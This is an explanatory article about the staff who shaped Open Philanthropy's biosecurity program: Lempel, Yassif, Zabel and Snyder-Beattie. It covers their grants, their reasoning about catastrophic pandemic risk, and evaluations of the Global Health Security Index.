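# The people who ran Open Philanthropy's biosecurity program

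## How the program began, and Howie Lempel's part in it

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is an American organization that researches causes and recommends grants to wealthy donors. Its biosecurity program supports work against pandemics, laboratory accidents and biological weapons. The organization has worked in this field since 2015, according to its *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*. Three people did the most to steer the program: Howie Lempel, who helped choose the cause; Jaime Yassif, its first specialist; and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs it today.

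Open Philanthropy grew out of a collaboration between GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for charities where donations do the most good, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. Good Ventures still supplies most of the money. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes that the foundation has no staff of its own, so others do the research and choose the grants. When Open Philanthropy announced its new name on 18 November 2025, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped the couple give away more than $4 billion. Other donors added over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025, and the old programs, including biosecurity, became funds that other donors can join.

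The program officer has most of the power within a program. Open Philanthropy advertised for its first specialist in this field in *Program Officer, Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness*. The job was to write the strategy, find and investigate grants, recommend them in consultation with colleagues, and publish the reasoning. The budget would start at $10–15 million a year and grow if good opportunities turned up. Grant pages usually name a grant investigator, the staff member who examined the grant, and those names help to date the handovers.

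| Period | Who led the biosecurity work | Role |
|---|---|---|
| By early 2015, into 2016 | Howie Lempel | Program officer for all global catastrophic risks |
| By August 2016, into 2018 | Jaime Yassif | First program officer for biosecurity |
| Late 2018 | Between program officers | Claire Zabel, a colleague, investigated a November 2018 grant |
| April 2019 to the present | Andrew Snyder-Beattie | Head of the program |

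### What counts as a global catastrophic biological risk

The technical name for the program's main target is now "global catastrophic biological risk." Monica Schoch-Spana and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed a working definition of the term in the journal *Health Security* in 2017, about two years after the program began. It covers events in which a biological agent could cause a sudden, extraordinary and widespread disaster that governments and the private sector could not control even by acting together. The agent may arise in nature, escape from a laboratory or be released deliberately. Left unchecked, the event would cause great loss of life and lasting damage to governments, economies, international relations or the stability of societies.

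Ordinary public health mostly falls outside this category. Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, but it is a steady burden that health services manage region by region, not a sudden event that overwhelms everyone at once. Much bioterrorism falls outside it too. Anthrax, the usual example, can kill many people where someone releases it, but victims do not infect others, so the harm stays local. A natural influenza could qualify because it spreads from person to person.

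The definition is awkward to apply because it doesn't specify a number of deaths. One could argue that COVID-19 met it, since governments plainly failed to contain the virus. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, at most a tenth of the number required by the cruder test that Lempel and his colleagues had used to pick the cause.

### Choosing the cause

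Lempel came to biosecurity from outside biology and medicine. He had studied mathematical economics and social studies, worked at the Brookings Institution and in the Manhattan District Attorney's white-collar crime bureau, and spent two years at Yale Law School. 80,000 Hours' *Author archive* records that he left Yale to join Open Philanthropy while it was still a project inside GiveWell. He describes his work there most fully in an August 2017 podcast interview, Wiblin and Lempel's *Howie Lempel on why we aren’t worried enough about the next pandemic*.

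The new funder started with a very long list of possible causes. Lempel and a few others looked briefly at each, doing some quick reading and talking to perhaps two or three experts. They asked how many people the problem affected and how badly, whether philanthropy was already funding enough work on it, and whether there were concrete things more money could do. 80,000 Hours, the career-advice charity that hosts the podcast, uses much the same tests, which it calls scale, neglectedness and tractability. Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, thought his organization had copied them from Open Philanthropy.

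GiveWell published its brief study of biosecurity in January 2014 (GiveWell 2014); the text is now available as Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity*. The study drew mainly on conversations with two foundation staff members and two heads of research centers. GiveWell called its work "rather cursory" and had found no systematic estimate of how large the risks were. It guessed that natural pandemics posed the biggest threat at the time and that new biotechnology could become a bigger one later.

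The ranking was much firmer a year later, when Open Philanthropy put biosecurity first in an early 2015 update on global catastrophic risks. It judged pandemics and biological weapons the most likely source of a massive disruption to civilization on its list, with the possible exception of artificial intelligence. Some biosecurity measures would also help against a natural outbreak soon and against a misused technology decades later, so the long-term work could show results along the way. Open Philanthropy also saw a danger that relying on short-run benefits might draw the program away from its long-run purpose.

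For catastrophes, the team needed a threshold for severity. They cared about future generations as well as people alive now, so they looked for events that could disrupt civilization's progress in reducing poverty and raising welfare. Nobody can measure that directly, so as a rule of thumb they asked which events could kill something like hundreds of millions of people in a short period. They applied this test to climate change, asteroids, nuclear war and new technologies.

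Could a natural pandemic get there? Lempel's main evidence was the influenza of 1918, which he said killed 3 to 5% of the world's population. With about 8.3 billion people alive today, the sum is simple:

- 3% of 8.3 billion is about 250 million deaths.
- 5% of 8.3 billion is about 415 million deaths.

Both meet the threshold, but the death toll used in the calculation is less certain than the calculation itself. GiveWell's study assumed that 500 million people, a third of humanity, were infected and 50 million died. That is about 3.3% of the world's population, equivalent to 275 million people today. But in a 2018 paper in the *American Journal of Epidemiology*, Peter Spreeuwenberg and colleagues estimated that about 17 million died, or roughly 1% of the population. The modern equivalent would be about 80 million deaths, which is below the threshold. The 1918 percentage also can't be applied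 directly to today, because medicine has improved and travel is faster. The experts Lempel asked disagreed about which of these changes matters more.

A deeper problem with using 1918 this way is that the pandemic that shows such a toll is possible also shows that societies can recover from one. Lempel accepted this. He thought it "absolutely plausible" that civilization would recover even from a billion deaths, but he did not want to rely on it, because there is no historical test at that scale and because liberal democracy and the institutions behind scientific progress are young. That is a decent argument for caution, but it does not establish that lasting damage begins at hundreds of millions of deaths, so the number is best read as a way to sort risks.

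Lempel considered natural pandemics much more likely in the short run, but he worried more about human causes of the very worst outcomes. Evolution does not favor pathogens that kill all their hosts, but that does not limit a malicious person. He gave the example of an influenza strain that kills 40 to 50% of the people it infects but does not pass between them, and imagined it spreading as widely as the 1918 virus. If half the world caught it, as he assumed, about a quarter of humanity would die. With GiveWell's lower infection figure of one third, the toll would be nearer a sixth, or 1.4 billion people. Lempel called his scenario a worst case and thought it unlikely. Someone who rejects the high estimates for 1918 can still accept the choice of cause on these grounds if they believe biotechnology will keep getting easier to misuse.

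### Was the field really neglected?

One objection is that governments already spend a lot on disease. GiveWell reported in its own study that US federal funding for civilian biosecurity was about $5.6 billion in 2012. Less than a tenth of that went to programs with no other purpose, but this was still a substantial sum, about $478 million.

Among private funders, the Sloan Foundation had spent about $44 million on biosecurity between 2000 and 2010 and then stopped. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had also left the field. GiveWell could find only one dedicated private program, at the Skoll Global Threats Fund. It spent about $1.5 million in 2011, roughly 1/300 of what the federal government spent on its dedicated programs.

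Lempel told Wiblin that biosecurity was unusual among Open Philanthropy's causes because most of the others lacked public money. He gave two reasons for philanthropists to fund it anyway. First, governments often cannot pay for policy advocacy, and outsiders have to hold them to account, but biosecurity had almost none of the think tanks and campaign groups found in most important policy fields. Second, governments are bad at preparing for worst cases. Congress renews most agencies' funding every couple of years, which gives officials little reason to work on something improbable and far off. He said even governments neglect measures aimed specifically at pandemics that could become global catastrophes.

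The answer is convincing for advocacy, because a few hundred thousand dollars can matter a great deal to a policy group with no other funders and may shift far larger public sums. It is much less convincing for medical research. Open Philanthropy's job advertisement listed drugs, vaccines and diagnostics among the program's possible interests. But the 2012 federal total already included about $1.3 billion for the National Institutes of Health, mainly for research, so a new donor would add relatively little.

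His point about worst cases is harder to assess, because almost any field looks neglected if it is defined narrowly enough. Lempel conceded that it was hard to say what counts as spending against pandemics. He had some independent support from the Bipartisan WMD Terrorism Research Center, an advocacy group, which in 2011 had given the United States an F on five of seven measures of readiness for a global biological crisis. But the government could have earned those grades by spending money badly rather than by spending too little. Coefficient Giving now defines neglectedness by the philanthropic resources a cause already attracts, which settles the objection by excluding government spending. A funder still has to judge what one more dollar would buy for each grant.

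### A self-described novice

Partway through the interview, Lempel noticed how often he cited conversations with experts and stopped to warn the audience. He said he had spent a year to a year and a half learning the subject, had no scientific or medical background, and wanted people to treat his views as those of "a novice".

The admission affects how much weight to give his judgments. He was good at comparing causes, which was his job, but he depended on specialists for the biology, and some of them ran organizations that might want funding. He acknowledged this too, saying that one of the hardest parts of foundation work is that people want to please whoever holds the money, so honest criticism takes a long time to earn. Open Philanthropy's solution was to hire an expert, ideally with ten years in the field, and let that person set the strategy. Lempel spent much of his time looking for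 one, and the search ended when Open Philanthropy hired Yassif.

### The first two grants

He made few grants himself. The two he discussed with Wiblin were small, and both were partly a way of learning the field.

The Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense was a bipartisan group of former senior officials who held four meetings in Washington to question experts and then wrote recommendations for US policy. Joe Lieberman, a former senator, and Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, chaired it. Lempel attended three of the meetings. In April 2015 Good Ventures gave the panel $300,000 towards a budget of about $570,000. The budget included $196,000 for honoraria, at $8,000 to $10,000 per person per event.

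When Open Philanthropy published the grant, it explained that the panel had raised only about $125,000 by early February 2015, had received all its early funding from the biodefense industry, and had postponed its third meeting. Open Philanthropy guessed that without the grant the panel would have cancelled its last two meetings and produced a less substantial report.

The panel's goals only partly matched Open Philanthropy's. It wanted to defend the United States rather than protect everyone, and it was likely to care more about agents such as anthrax, which cannot cause a pandemic. Open Philanthropy still expected to consider the recommendations improvements, and it hoped that watching specialists set priorities would help it set its own.

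The panel's report came out in October 2015 with 33 recommendations. By 2017 Lempel could point to a meeting with Joe Biden, then vice president, several congressional hearings, and some members of Congress who looked like future champions of the cause. He called the early signs "incredibly successful", but noted that he had not been there for all of the follow-up. Open Philanthropy had firmer evidence when it renewed the grant in 2016, because bills in the House and Senate contained two of the panel's three overarching recommendations, a White House coordinating council and a national biodefense strategy. Congress required such a strategy in December 2016, and the White House published one in 2018. It is difficult to say how much of this the panel caused. Open Philanthropy thought it reasonable to credit the report, since the bills echoed its specific proposals, but it acknowledged that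 similar legislation might have appeared anyway, and its evaluation relied on materials from the panel's own staff.

Open Philanthropy renewed its support for the panel in 2016 with $1.3 million, then added $500,000 in early 2017 and about $2.6 million in January 2018. The panel later became the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, and Open Philanthropy's *Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense* (2020) records $2.97 million for 2020 and further grants of $1.35 million, $5.2 million and, most recently, $4.6 million. The grants total about $18.8 million, more than sixty times the original one.

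Lempel's other example was iGEM, an international competition in which students engineer organisms to do useful things. One team had built bacteria that could show whether heroin was pure. Lempel didn't think the students were handling anything especially dangerous, but many of them would become leading synthetic biologists, and he wanted them to pick up habits of caution early.

Open Philanthropy's *iGEM synthetic biology safety and security* (2016) describes the grant of $520,000 over three years, with $450,000 for a new safety and security employee and $70,000 for a pilot workshop. The employee would screen projects before teams began work with risky materials. Open Philanthropy also hoped governments might use the competition to test new biosecurity rules before imposing them elsewhere. Its main worry was that the competition would leave the new employee no time for these wider experiments.

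When asked in 2017 whether the grant had worked, Lempel said it was too early to tell. Later grants are only indirect evidence that it did. Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $420,000 in November 2018 and another $940,000 in April 2020, so it was presumably satisfied. By then, however, it justified the money on the grounds that iGEM could raise awareness of biosecurity among synthetic biologists, and no longer mentioned the testing ground. A change in awareness is much harder to check than whether a government tried out a rule.

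### Lempel's later posts

Lempel had left Open Philanthropy by the time of the August 2017 interview. He went on to work at 80,000 Hours, where he was chief of staff before becoming chief executive in May 2022, when its founding head became president (80,000 Hours, 2022). That November, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, he also became interim chief executive of Effective Ventures UK, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours and several related projects. He handed over that job to Rob Gledhill in 2023 (*Announcing Rob Gledhill as the new CEO of EV UK*).

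*80,000 Hours is looking for a new CEO* announced on 29 November 2023 that Lempel was leaving for a position at Open Philanthropy, and 80,000 Hours (2024) named Niel Bowerman as his successor in January. According to his Open Philanthropy staff profile, Lempel advised the chief executive after he returned and led all the work on global catastrophic risks on an interim basis. That work included artificial intelligence, forecasting and biosecurity, so he was again responsible for the program he had helped to start, which Snyder-Beattie led by then.

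Lempel has since left the program. Forethought's *Howie Lempel* lists him as a member of the organization's board and describes his work as consulting for and advising people and groups preparing for artificial general intelligence.

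## Jaime Yassif and the building of a biosecurity field

When Jaime Yassif joined Open Philanthropy in 2016, she had millions of dollars a year to spend in a field with few specialists. Most of her grants went into field-building, which means paying for institutions, training and meetings to develop experts before a crisis. A funder might give a think tank several years of unrestricted money so it can hire people whose jobs don't depend on the next contract, or pay for fellowships that bring young scientists into policy work. Experts take years to train, so a government facing an outbreak has to rely on those already trained. But the benefits of field-building arrive late and are hard to trace to any one grant.

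Open Philanthropy was inclined toward this approach before it hired her. In its job posting, it asked for a "founding" program officer and told applicants it was particularly interested in long-term support for research and advocacy institutions, as well as early-stage research and demonstration projects. It wanted someone who knew the officials, researchers and charities in the field, and who understood the language of medicine, public health, defense and arms control.

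Yassif, who has a doctorate in biophysics from Berkeley, had worked on both the military and the medical side of the US government. According to Open Philanthropy's *New Team Members*, she came from the Department of Defense, where she focused on overseeing the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program. Congress created the program at the end of the Cold War to secure and destroy Soviet weapons of mass destruction, and the program later paid to secure laboratories that held dangerous pathogens. During the same period she worked on the Global Health Security Agenda, a partnership of countries that have agreed to improve how they detect and stop outbreaks. There she did some of the early work toward the World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluations, in which outside experts score a country's readiness.

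She had a good deal of freedom in the new job. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, explained the rule for program officers at a public meeting, transcribed in *GiveWell NYC Research Event May 22, 2017* (2017). He and Cari Tuna had to be convinced by half of an officer's grants. For another 40%, they only had to see how they might agree if they knew more. The officer could make the last 10% on trust, provided there was no major downside.

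### The case for the largest pandemics

Yassif (2017) explained her reasoning in *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, a two-page article in the journal *Health Security*. She focused on pandemics that could kill more than 100 million people, but also considered slower routes to disaster, such as widespread damage to fertility. She argued that a pandemic of that size would probably cause a chain of failures in the systems people depend on, which would make the pandemic even worse. She also thought an engineered pathogen was more likely than a natural one to cause such a catastrophe.

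From this she concluded that the field needed practical steps, especially better diagnostic tests and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. Nobody can stockpile a vaccine against a virus that does not exist yet, but a broad antiviral might still work on it. She wrote that Open Philanthropy was most interested in tools suited to novel pathogens, particularly ones that people might engineer in the coming decades.

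The chain of failures is the least tested part of the argument. COVID-19 disrupted supply chains and overwhelmed hospitals, but electricity, food distribution and governments mostly kept going, which is some evidence of resilience. However, COVID-19's death toll in its first two years was less than a sixth of the 100 million Yassif had in mind, so it is only weak evidence about what would happen in a pandemic that deadly.

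The large biosecurity grants of Yassif's time went mainly to policy organizations, where Open Philanthropy thought money was scarcest, although her article might lead readers to expect mostly grants to laboratories.

### What Open Philanthropy paid for

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | $2,744,000 | Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative, three years |
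| January 2017 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | $16,000,000 | General support and work on catastrophic risks, three years |
| March 2017 | Georgetown Center for Global Health Science and Security | $3,500,000 | General support, three years |
| October 2017 | Nuclear Threat Initiative | $6,000,000 | Biosecurity program, three years |
| February 2018 | Center for Global Development | $49,942 | Research on pandemic policy |
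| By June 2018 | US National Academies | $452,545 | International meeting on dual-use research |
| June 2018 | Johns Hopkins and SynBioBeta | $169,600 | Fellowships and a panel at a synthetic biology conference |

The clearest example of field-building is the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative, which takes about 28 early-career fellows a year and introduces them to senior experts and to parts of the field outside their own. The Department of Defense had paid for the first five years and was not planning to renew, for reasons unrelated to the program's quality. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* explains that a small pool of experts would limit how fast the field could grow, and that fellows might later bring their knowledge and contacts into government. The grant comes to about $33,000 per fellow, including events for alumni. Open Philanthropy thought highly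 of the program partly because Yassif did, and it disclosed that she had been a fellow in 2012.

The $16 million grant, Open Philanthropy's largest in biosecurity up to then, was meant to fill two gaps. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) explains that the field had little independent policy research and almost no recent work on global catastrophes. The center had been influential around the time of the 2001 anthrax attacks, but Open Philanthropy saw less evidence of impact since then. It blamed this partly on government contracts, which took up senior staff's time and made it harder for them to criticize the government.

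The money was spread across several uses each year:

- About $1.5 million would buy staff time, so that the center could drop projects it considered less important.
- Between $1 million and $1.3 million would pay for new staff, including a communications director.
- Between $1.2 million and $1.5 million would cover the direct costs of projects.
- About $1.3 million would partly replace unrestricted money the center had lost when it moved to Johns Hopkins from UPMC, a hospital group in Pittsburgh.

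Open Philanthropy expected the center's budget to rise from $5.3 million a year to about $8 million. Its contribution averaged $5.3 million a year, or about two-thirds of the new total. This made the center less dependent on government but heavily dependent on one donor. That was probably still an improvement for a group that wanted to give governments candid advice, because Open Philanthropy attached few conditions. But it left the center vulnerable if Open Philanthropy decided to stop funding it, and in a poor position to criticize Open Philanthropy's ideas.

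Only about a third of the center's money and staff time was to go to catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy accepted this because small and large outbreaks require many of the same systems, and an epidemic that health officials stop early never becomes a global catastrophe. This is a good argument for natural outbreaks that start in one place, but a weaker one for the deliberate attacks that worried Yassif most, since an attacker could release a pathogen in several cities at once.

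She made a similar compromise with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit that former senator Sam Nunn and the media owner Ted Turner founded in 2001 to reduce the danger from weapons of mass destruction. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Nuclear Threat Initiative*, which names Yassif as grant investigator, that it expected only "a moderate level of engagement" with catastrophic risk. It was paying for NTI's experience negotiating with foreign governments, and for Elizabeth Cameron, a former White House official who had just joined NTI to run its biosecurity program. The planned work included projects in China, international norms for risky research, and new ideas for detecting outbreaks.

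The smaller grants were for bringing people together. Countries have very different rules for dual-use research, which has a legitimate purpose but could also be used to cause harm. Longterm Wiki's *National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine* reproduces Open Philanthropy's case for a meeting of scientists, funders and officials, held in Zagreb in June 2018. Open Philanthropy thought that many countries were expanding their biotechnology without adequate safeguards and that there was little agreement on how to govern it. The same month, it gave $127,600 to Johns Hopkins and $42,000 to SynBioBeta, a synthetic biology conference, so that biosecurity fellows could attend. As with the iGEM grant, the aim was to reach the people building the technology as well as those who worry about it.

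### Did the grants rebuild the field?

According to her NTI biography, *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD*, Yassif recommended and managed about $40 million in grants, "which rebuilt the field." The biography also credits her with new work in China and India and with Clade X, a 2018 exercise in which former officials played members of a US National Security Council facing an engineered virus. The claim about rebuilding the field is repeated in *Jaime M. Yassif, Ph.D*, her biography as a congressional witness in December 2021. It is an employer's description of a senior colleague, and the second biography does not independently confirm it.

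The $40 million total is plausible. The grants in the table come to about $29 million, and renewals for the Blue Ribbon Study Panel between 2016 and January 2018 add $4.4 million. Johns Hopkins received almost half of the $40 million.

"Rebuilt" is harder to justify, because both of the largest grantees existed long before Yassif arrived. The money enlarged them and turned some of their attention to catastrophes. Some evidence suggests that other people followed. Claire Zabel, the colleague who later covered for Yassif, pointed to a special issue of *Health Security* on global catastrophic biological risks that had attracted many articles. But the journal belongs to the Johns Hopkins center, whose work on the subject Open Philanthropy was funding, so this isn't very independent evidence either.

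Open Philanthropy had not published its own evaluation. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky saw "hints of impact" in criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, the causes where the organization's giving was most mature. He reported internal reviews of results for those two programs but none for biosecurity.

The two main grantees have kept returning to Open Philanthropy, although a field that could stand on its own would eventually attract other donors. Open Philanthropy renewed its support for the Johns Hopkins center in September 2019 with $20,192,755 over three years, which also covered the fellowship program. Good Ventures' *CHS* gives the original figure as $19.5 million, before an increase that Open Philanthropy recorded in July 2022. The center received another $10 million over three years in 2023, about half as much per year as the previous award, as well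 as $381,220 and then $86,981 for a scholarship scheme. The Johns Hopkins grants total about $49.5 million.

NTI's history is similar. Open Philanthropy gave it $8 million in February 2020, $500,000 for work on COVID-19 that May, $1.25 million in December 2021 and $7,831,500 in 2023. One purpose of the 2023 grant was to "build the field", which Yassif had begun doing seven years earlier. She seems to have kept a small field going and made it bigger and more focused on worst cases, but it is still unknown whether the field could survive without Open Philanthropy.

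### The Global Health Security Index

One of Yassif's projects was an index whose predictions a real pandemic could test. The Joint External Evaluations she had worked on in government are voluntary, so a country can avoid an embarrassing score by not inviting evaluators. In February 2017, *Protecting the Nation from Health Security Threats*, an article in *Health Security*, called for an international index that would measure progress independently. Open Philanthropy helped pay for one through a July 2018 grant to NTI.

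The Global Health Security Index, which NTI produced with Johns Hopkins and the Economist Intelligence Unit, covers 195 countries. Researchers use public information to answer the same 140 questions about each country. The questions are on six subjects: preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding to them, the health system, compliance with international norms, and wider risks such as political instability. The researchers combine the answers into a score from 0 to 100.

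The first edition came out in October 2019, a few months before COVID-19. The United States came first with 83.5, Britain came second with 77.9, and the average score was 40.2. In February 2020 President Trump held up the ranking at a White House briefing as evidence that the country was ready. By the end of 2021 the United States had reported more than 800,000 deaths from the disease.

Outcomes across the world are a better test of a 195-country ranking than one bad result for the top country. In a 2020 paper in *Epidemiology & Infection*, Najmul Haider and colleagues compared index scores with how quickly each country found its first case and with its deaths per million up to 1 July 2020. Scores correlated only weakly with deaths, at 0.31, and in the wrong direction, since higher-scoring countries tended to report slightly more deaths. In a regression, each extra percentage point of population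 aged 65 or over went with about 10% more deaths, while the index score had no significant effect. Scores from the Joint External Evaluations predicted outcomes no better.

That result has two likely sources of bias. Rich countries score well on the index, but they have older populations, who are much more likely to die of COVID-19, and they count deaths more completely. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues tried to correct for both in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023. They used estimates of excess deaths, which include deaths that governments missed, and compared each country's total with what its age structure would predict. After they also adjusted for income, higher scores were associated with lower mortality (coefficient −0.21, 95% confidence interval −0.35 to −0.08).

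This is the better comparison, but its result depended on one set of estimates, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, and disappeared when the team used figures from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Jennifer Nuzzo and Jessica Bell, who had helped run the index, also co-wrote the paper. The index seems useful as a list of what a country lacks, since a government can see that it has too few laboratories and build some. It is a poor guide to which countries will do well, because it mostly measures capacity rather than whether leaders will use it.

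### From funder to grantee

Yassif left Open Philanthropy for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which she had funded. In November 2018 (the date given in Good Ventures' *Nuclear Threat Initiative*), Open Philanthropy recommended a further $1,904,942 to NTI over three years for projects on catastrophic biological risks. NTI announced that Yassif would join as a senior fellow to carry out these projects. She would work on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, and on reducing the threat from powerful actors such as states.

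Zabel investigated the grant, so Yassif did not formally assess the money for her own next job. NTI was also open about the connection, but Open Philanthropy published the grant without mentioning Yassif. When Yassif investigated the $6 million grant in 2017, Open Philanthropy had also not disclosed that she had worked with NTI earlier in her career, although it had disclosed her much slighter link to the Johns Hopkins fellowship.

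Nothing here suggests that the grants were bad. NTI was an obvious choice for international work on biological weapons, and Yassif was an obvious person to hire. But readers could not tell from the grant page that Zabel was judging a proposal that would employ a colleague. Such arrangements are hard to avoid in a small field where one donor funds much of the work, because the experts who can judge a grant are often the ones who might receive it. This makes it more important for the funder to disclose them fully.

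At NTI, Yassif worked on governments' motives as well as laboratory safety. In *Preventing Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, Cameron, Yassif and colleagues (2020) drew lessons from an exercise they had run for senior leaders at the Munich Security Conference, and thanked Open Philanthropy for making it possible. In *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023) called COVID-19 "a warning shot" and looked for ways to persuade states not to develop or use biological weapons. This approach matters because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors to check whether states comply.

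She also helped establish the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which works on safeguards for biotechnology, including checks on who orders synthetic DNA. NTI's *Jaime Yassif, Ph.D., Named Vice President, Global Biological Policy and Programs* announced her promotion to run its biosecurity program, a post she held by July 2023. In her later years there, the program began working on the risk that artificial intelligence could help people design pathogens, and NTI argued for limiting access to the most dangerous biological data. She stepped down at the end of 2025 and then advised NTI as a consultant. NTI now lists her as former staff, affiliated with Technology Governance Solutions, LLC.

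### Between program officers

Her departure left the program without a specialist until April 2019. Karnofsky described it as "largely in transition" during 2018 and highlighted little besides grants to NTI and the Blue Ribbon panel. Zabel, a program officer for all global catastrophic risks, provided some continuity because she had been spending about half her time on biosecurity while Yassif was still there.

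Zabel said in a 2018 talk at Effective Altruism Global, a conference for people who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, that the work focused on events that could derail or destroy civilization in the long term. Its aim was to protect the long-term future more than to help people now. She acknowledged that some biosecurity experts worried such speculative concerns would draw money away from people who were already suffering, and called the worry "very reasonable".

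Field-building continued, but with more doubt about how to do it. Open Philanthropy had issued a call for research on biological risks in January 2018, partly to "enable field growth" through early-career people. Zabel's own project, which had accepted six applicants, paid for graduate study and internships for people who shared the program's concern with catastrophe. She wasn't sure that a lack of money was holding such people back. She also feared that funding a career path would look like a strong endorsement of it, when nobody yet knew which paths were best.

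Her colleagues Heather Youngs and Chris Somerville had meanwhile looked into vaccines and antivirals. They found few hard scientific barriers to making effective vaccines very quickly. This soon proved correct when regulators authorized the first messenger RNA vaccine for COVID-19 within eleven months of the virus's genome becoming public. Youngs and Somerville also thought researchers had neglected antivirals. Open Philanthropy was funding the biochemist David Baker's attempt to design a universal influenza vaccine, which Zabel called "a long shot".

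Zabel spent much of the talk on secrecy. An information hazard is true information that could cause harm if it spreads, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has pointed out that well-meaning groups are bad at containing it. Suppose 20 people each have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that something is safe to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Zabel therefore gave cautious colleagues a veto. At the time, she was withholding a document from someone she trusted because one adviser objected, even though she thought the adviser was wrong. She admitted that too much secrecy makes it hard to recruit people or explain what needs doing, both of which the program had to do to build a field.

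Zabel's advice on where newcomers should concentrate departed from the reasoning behind the big Johns Hopkins grant, which had relied on the overlap between ordinary preparedness and preparedness for a catastrophe. She suggested looking for measures useful only in a very bad emergency, because people who deal with everyday outbreaks have little reason to work on them. She also singled out threats from states and from the newest synthetic biology, where officials face little public pressure to act because nothing has happened yet.

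## Andrew Snyder-Beattie and planning for the worst case

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who took over the program in April 2019, had already spent years working on the kind of emergency Zabel wanted newcomers to prepare for. He majored in economics, donated to charities that work on deflecting asteroids, and wrote his master's thesis on the chances of finding alien life. He now considers the donations and the thesis rather silly ways to protect humanity. He later became director of research at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to human survival. According to Coefficient Giving's *Andrew Snyder-Beattie*, he built research programs in biosecurity there, earned a doctorate in zoology, and went through the same Johns Hopkins fellowship as Yassif.

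Most people around him at Oxford worked on artificial intelligence. Many people elsewhere worked on biosecurity, but very few of them thought about the worst cases, and that drew him to the subject. After he left the research director's job, Open Philanthropy recommended a gift of £20,000 ($26,086) to the university. Good Ventures records it as support for the Mathematical Ecology Research Group and for Snyder-Beattie's own research costs. Though the gift was small, he has, like Yassif, both benefited from the program's grants and helped make them.

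In *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, Karnofsky described the program as "in transition for most of 2019" and highlighted only one biosecurity grant, the Johns Hopkins renewal. In February 2020, Snyder-Beattie was phoning lobbyists to get them to take COVID-19 seriously, and people warned him about crying wolf. He had assumed that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would handle a pandemic competently, and was shocked when it didn't. The program's grants that spring included the one to NTI for work on the disease.

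Some of his later grants continued Yassif's field-building. He investigated Open Philanthropy's two-year, $480,000 grant to the Federation of American Scientists for a biosecurity fellowship. Politico reported that in 2023 Open Philanthropy gave more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advises the US government, for work on AI and biosecurity. That is about as much as the Johns Hopkins center received in 2017, though only part of the RAND money was for biosecurity.

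Open Philanthropy lists 24 biosecurity grants from roughly 2023 to 2025, totaling about $32 million. About half went to three policy organizations: $6.5 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, $5.1 million to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and $4.6 million to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. The technical grants include $3.4 million for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which searches sewage for unknown pathogens, $2.3 million to the drug company Exscientia for antiviral research, and $754,525 for a study of far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that can disinfect the air in occupied rooms.

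### A 1 to 3% chance of extinction

Snyder-Beattie uses the same three tests as Lempel, but he applies them to human survival rather than to hundreds of millions of deaths. He gave his reasoning in an interview with 80,000 Hours, which Wiblin recorded in August 2025:

- **Scale:** There is a 1 to 3% chance in our lifetimes of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival.
- **Neglectedness:** Fewer than 100 people work full time on strategies that cover the worst cases.
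- **Tractability:** There is a concrete plan that could cut the risk substantially, whereas it is much less clear what would work for AI.

He concluded that an extra person might do more good in biosecurity than in AI safety, even if AI is the larger danger. He assumed a 30% chance of extinction from AI and said the two risks were probably within an order of magnitude of each other. That is true only at the top of his range for biological risk, 3%, where the gap is a factor of 10. At 1%, it is a factor of 30. For his conclusion to hold, biosecurity's advantages in neglectedness and tractability must together make up the difference.

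Stephen McAleese, who tracks the size of the AI safety field, estimated in 2025 that it had about 1,100 full-time workers, 11 times Snyder-Beattie's figure for biosecurity. If the value of one more worker falls in proportion to the number already in a field, this difference is just enough to close the gap when the biological risk is 3%. If the risk is 1%, biosecurity also has to be almost three times as tractable. That isn't absurd, though the headcounts are not very comparable, because Snyder-Beattie's leaves out everyone who works on ordinary vaccines and disease surveillance, some of whose work would help in a catastrophe. But someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% needs to make up a factor of only 3 to 10, which makes Snyder-Beattie's argument much easier to accept.

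The 1 to 3% is a personal judgment, not the output of a model. History helps estimate only one part of it, the risk from nature. In a 2019 paper in *Scientific Reports*, Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated an upper bound on that risk using the fact that humans have survived for about 200,000 years. If the annual chance of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be (1 − 1/14,000)^200,000, or less than one in a million. They thought the true annual risk was probably below 1 in 87,000, which is less than 0.1% over an 80-year life.

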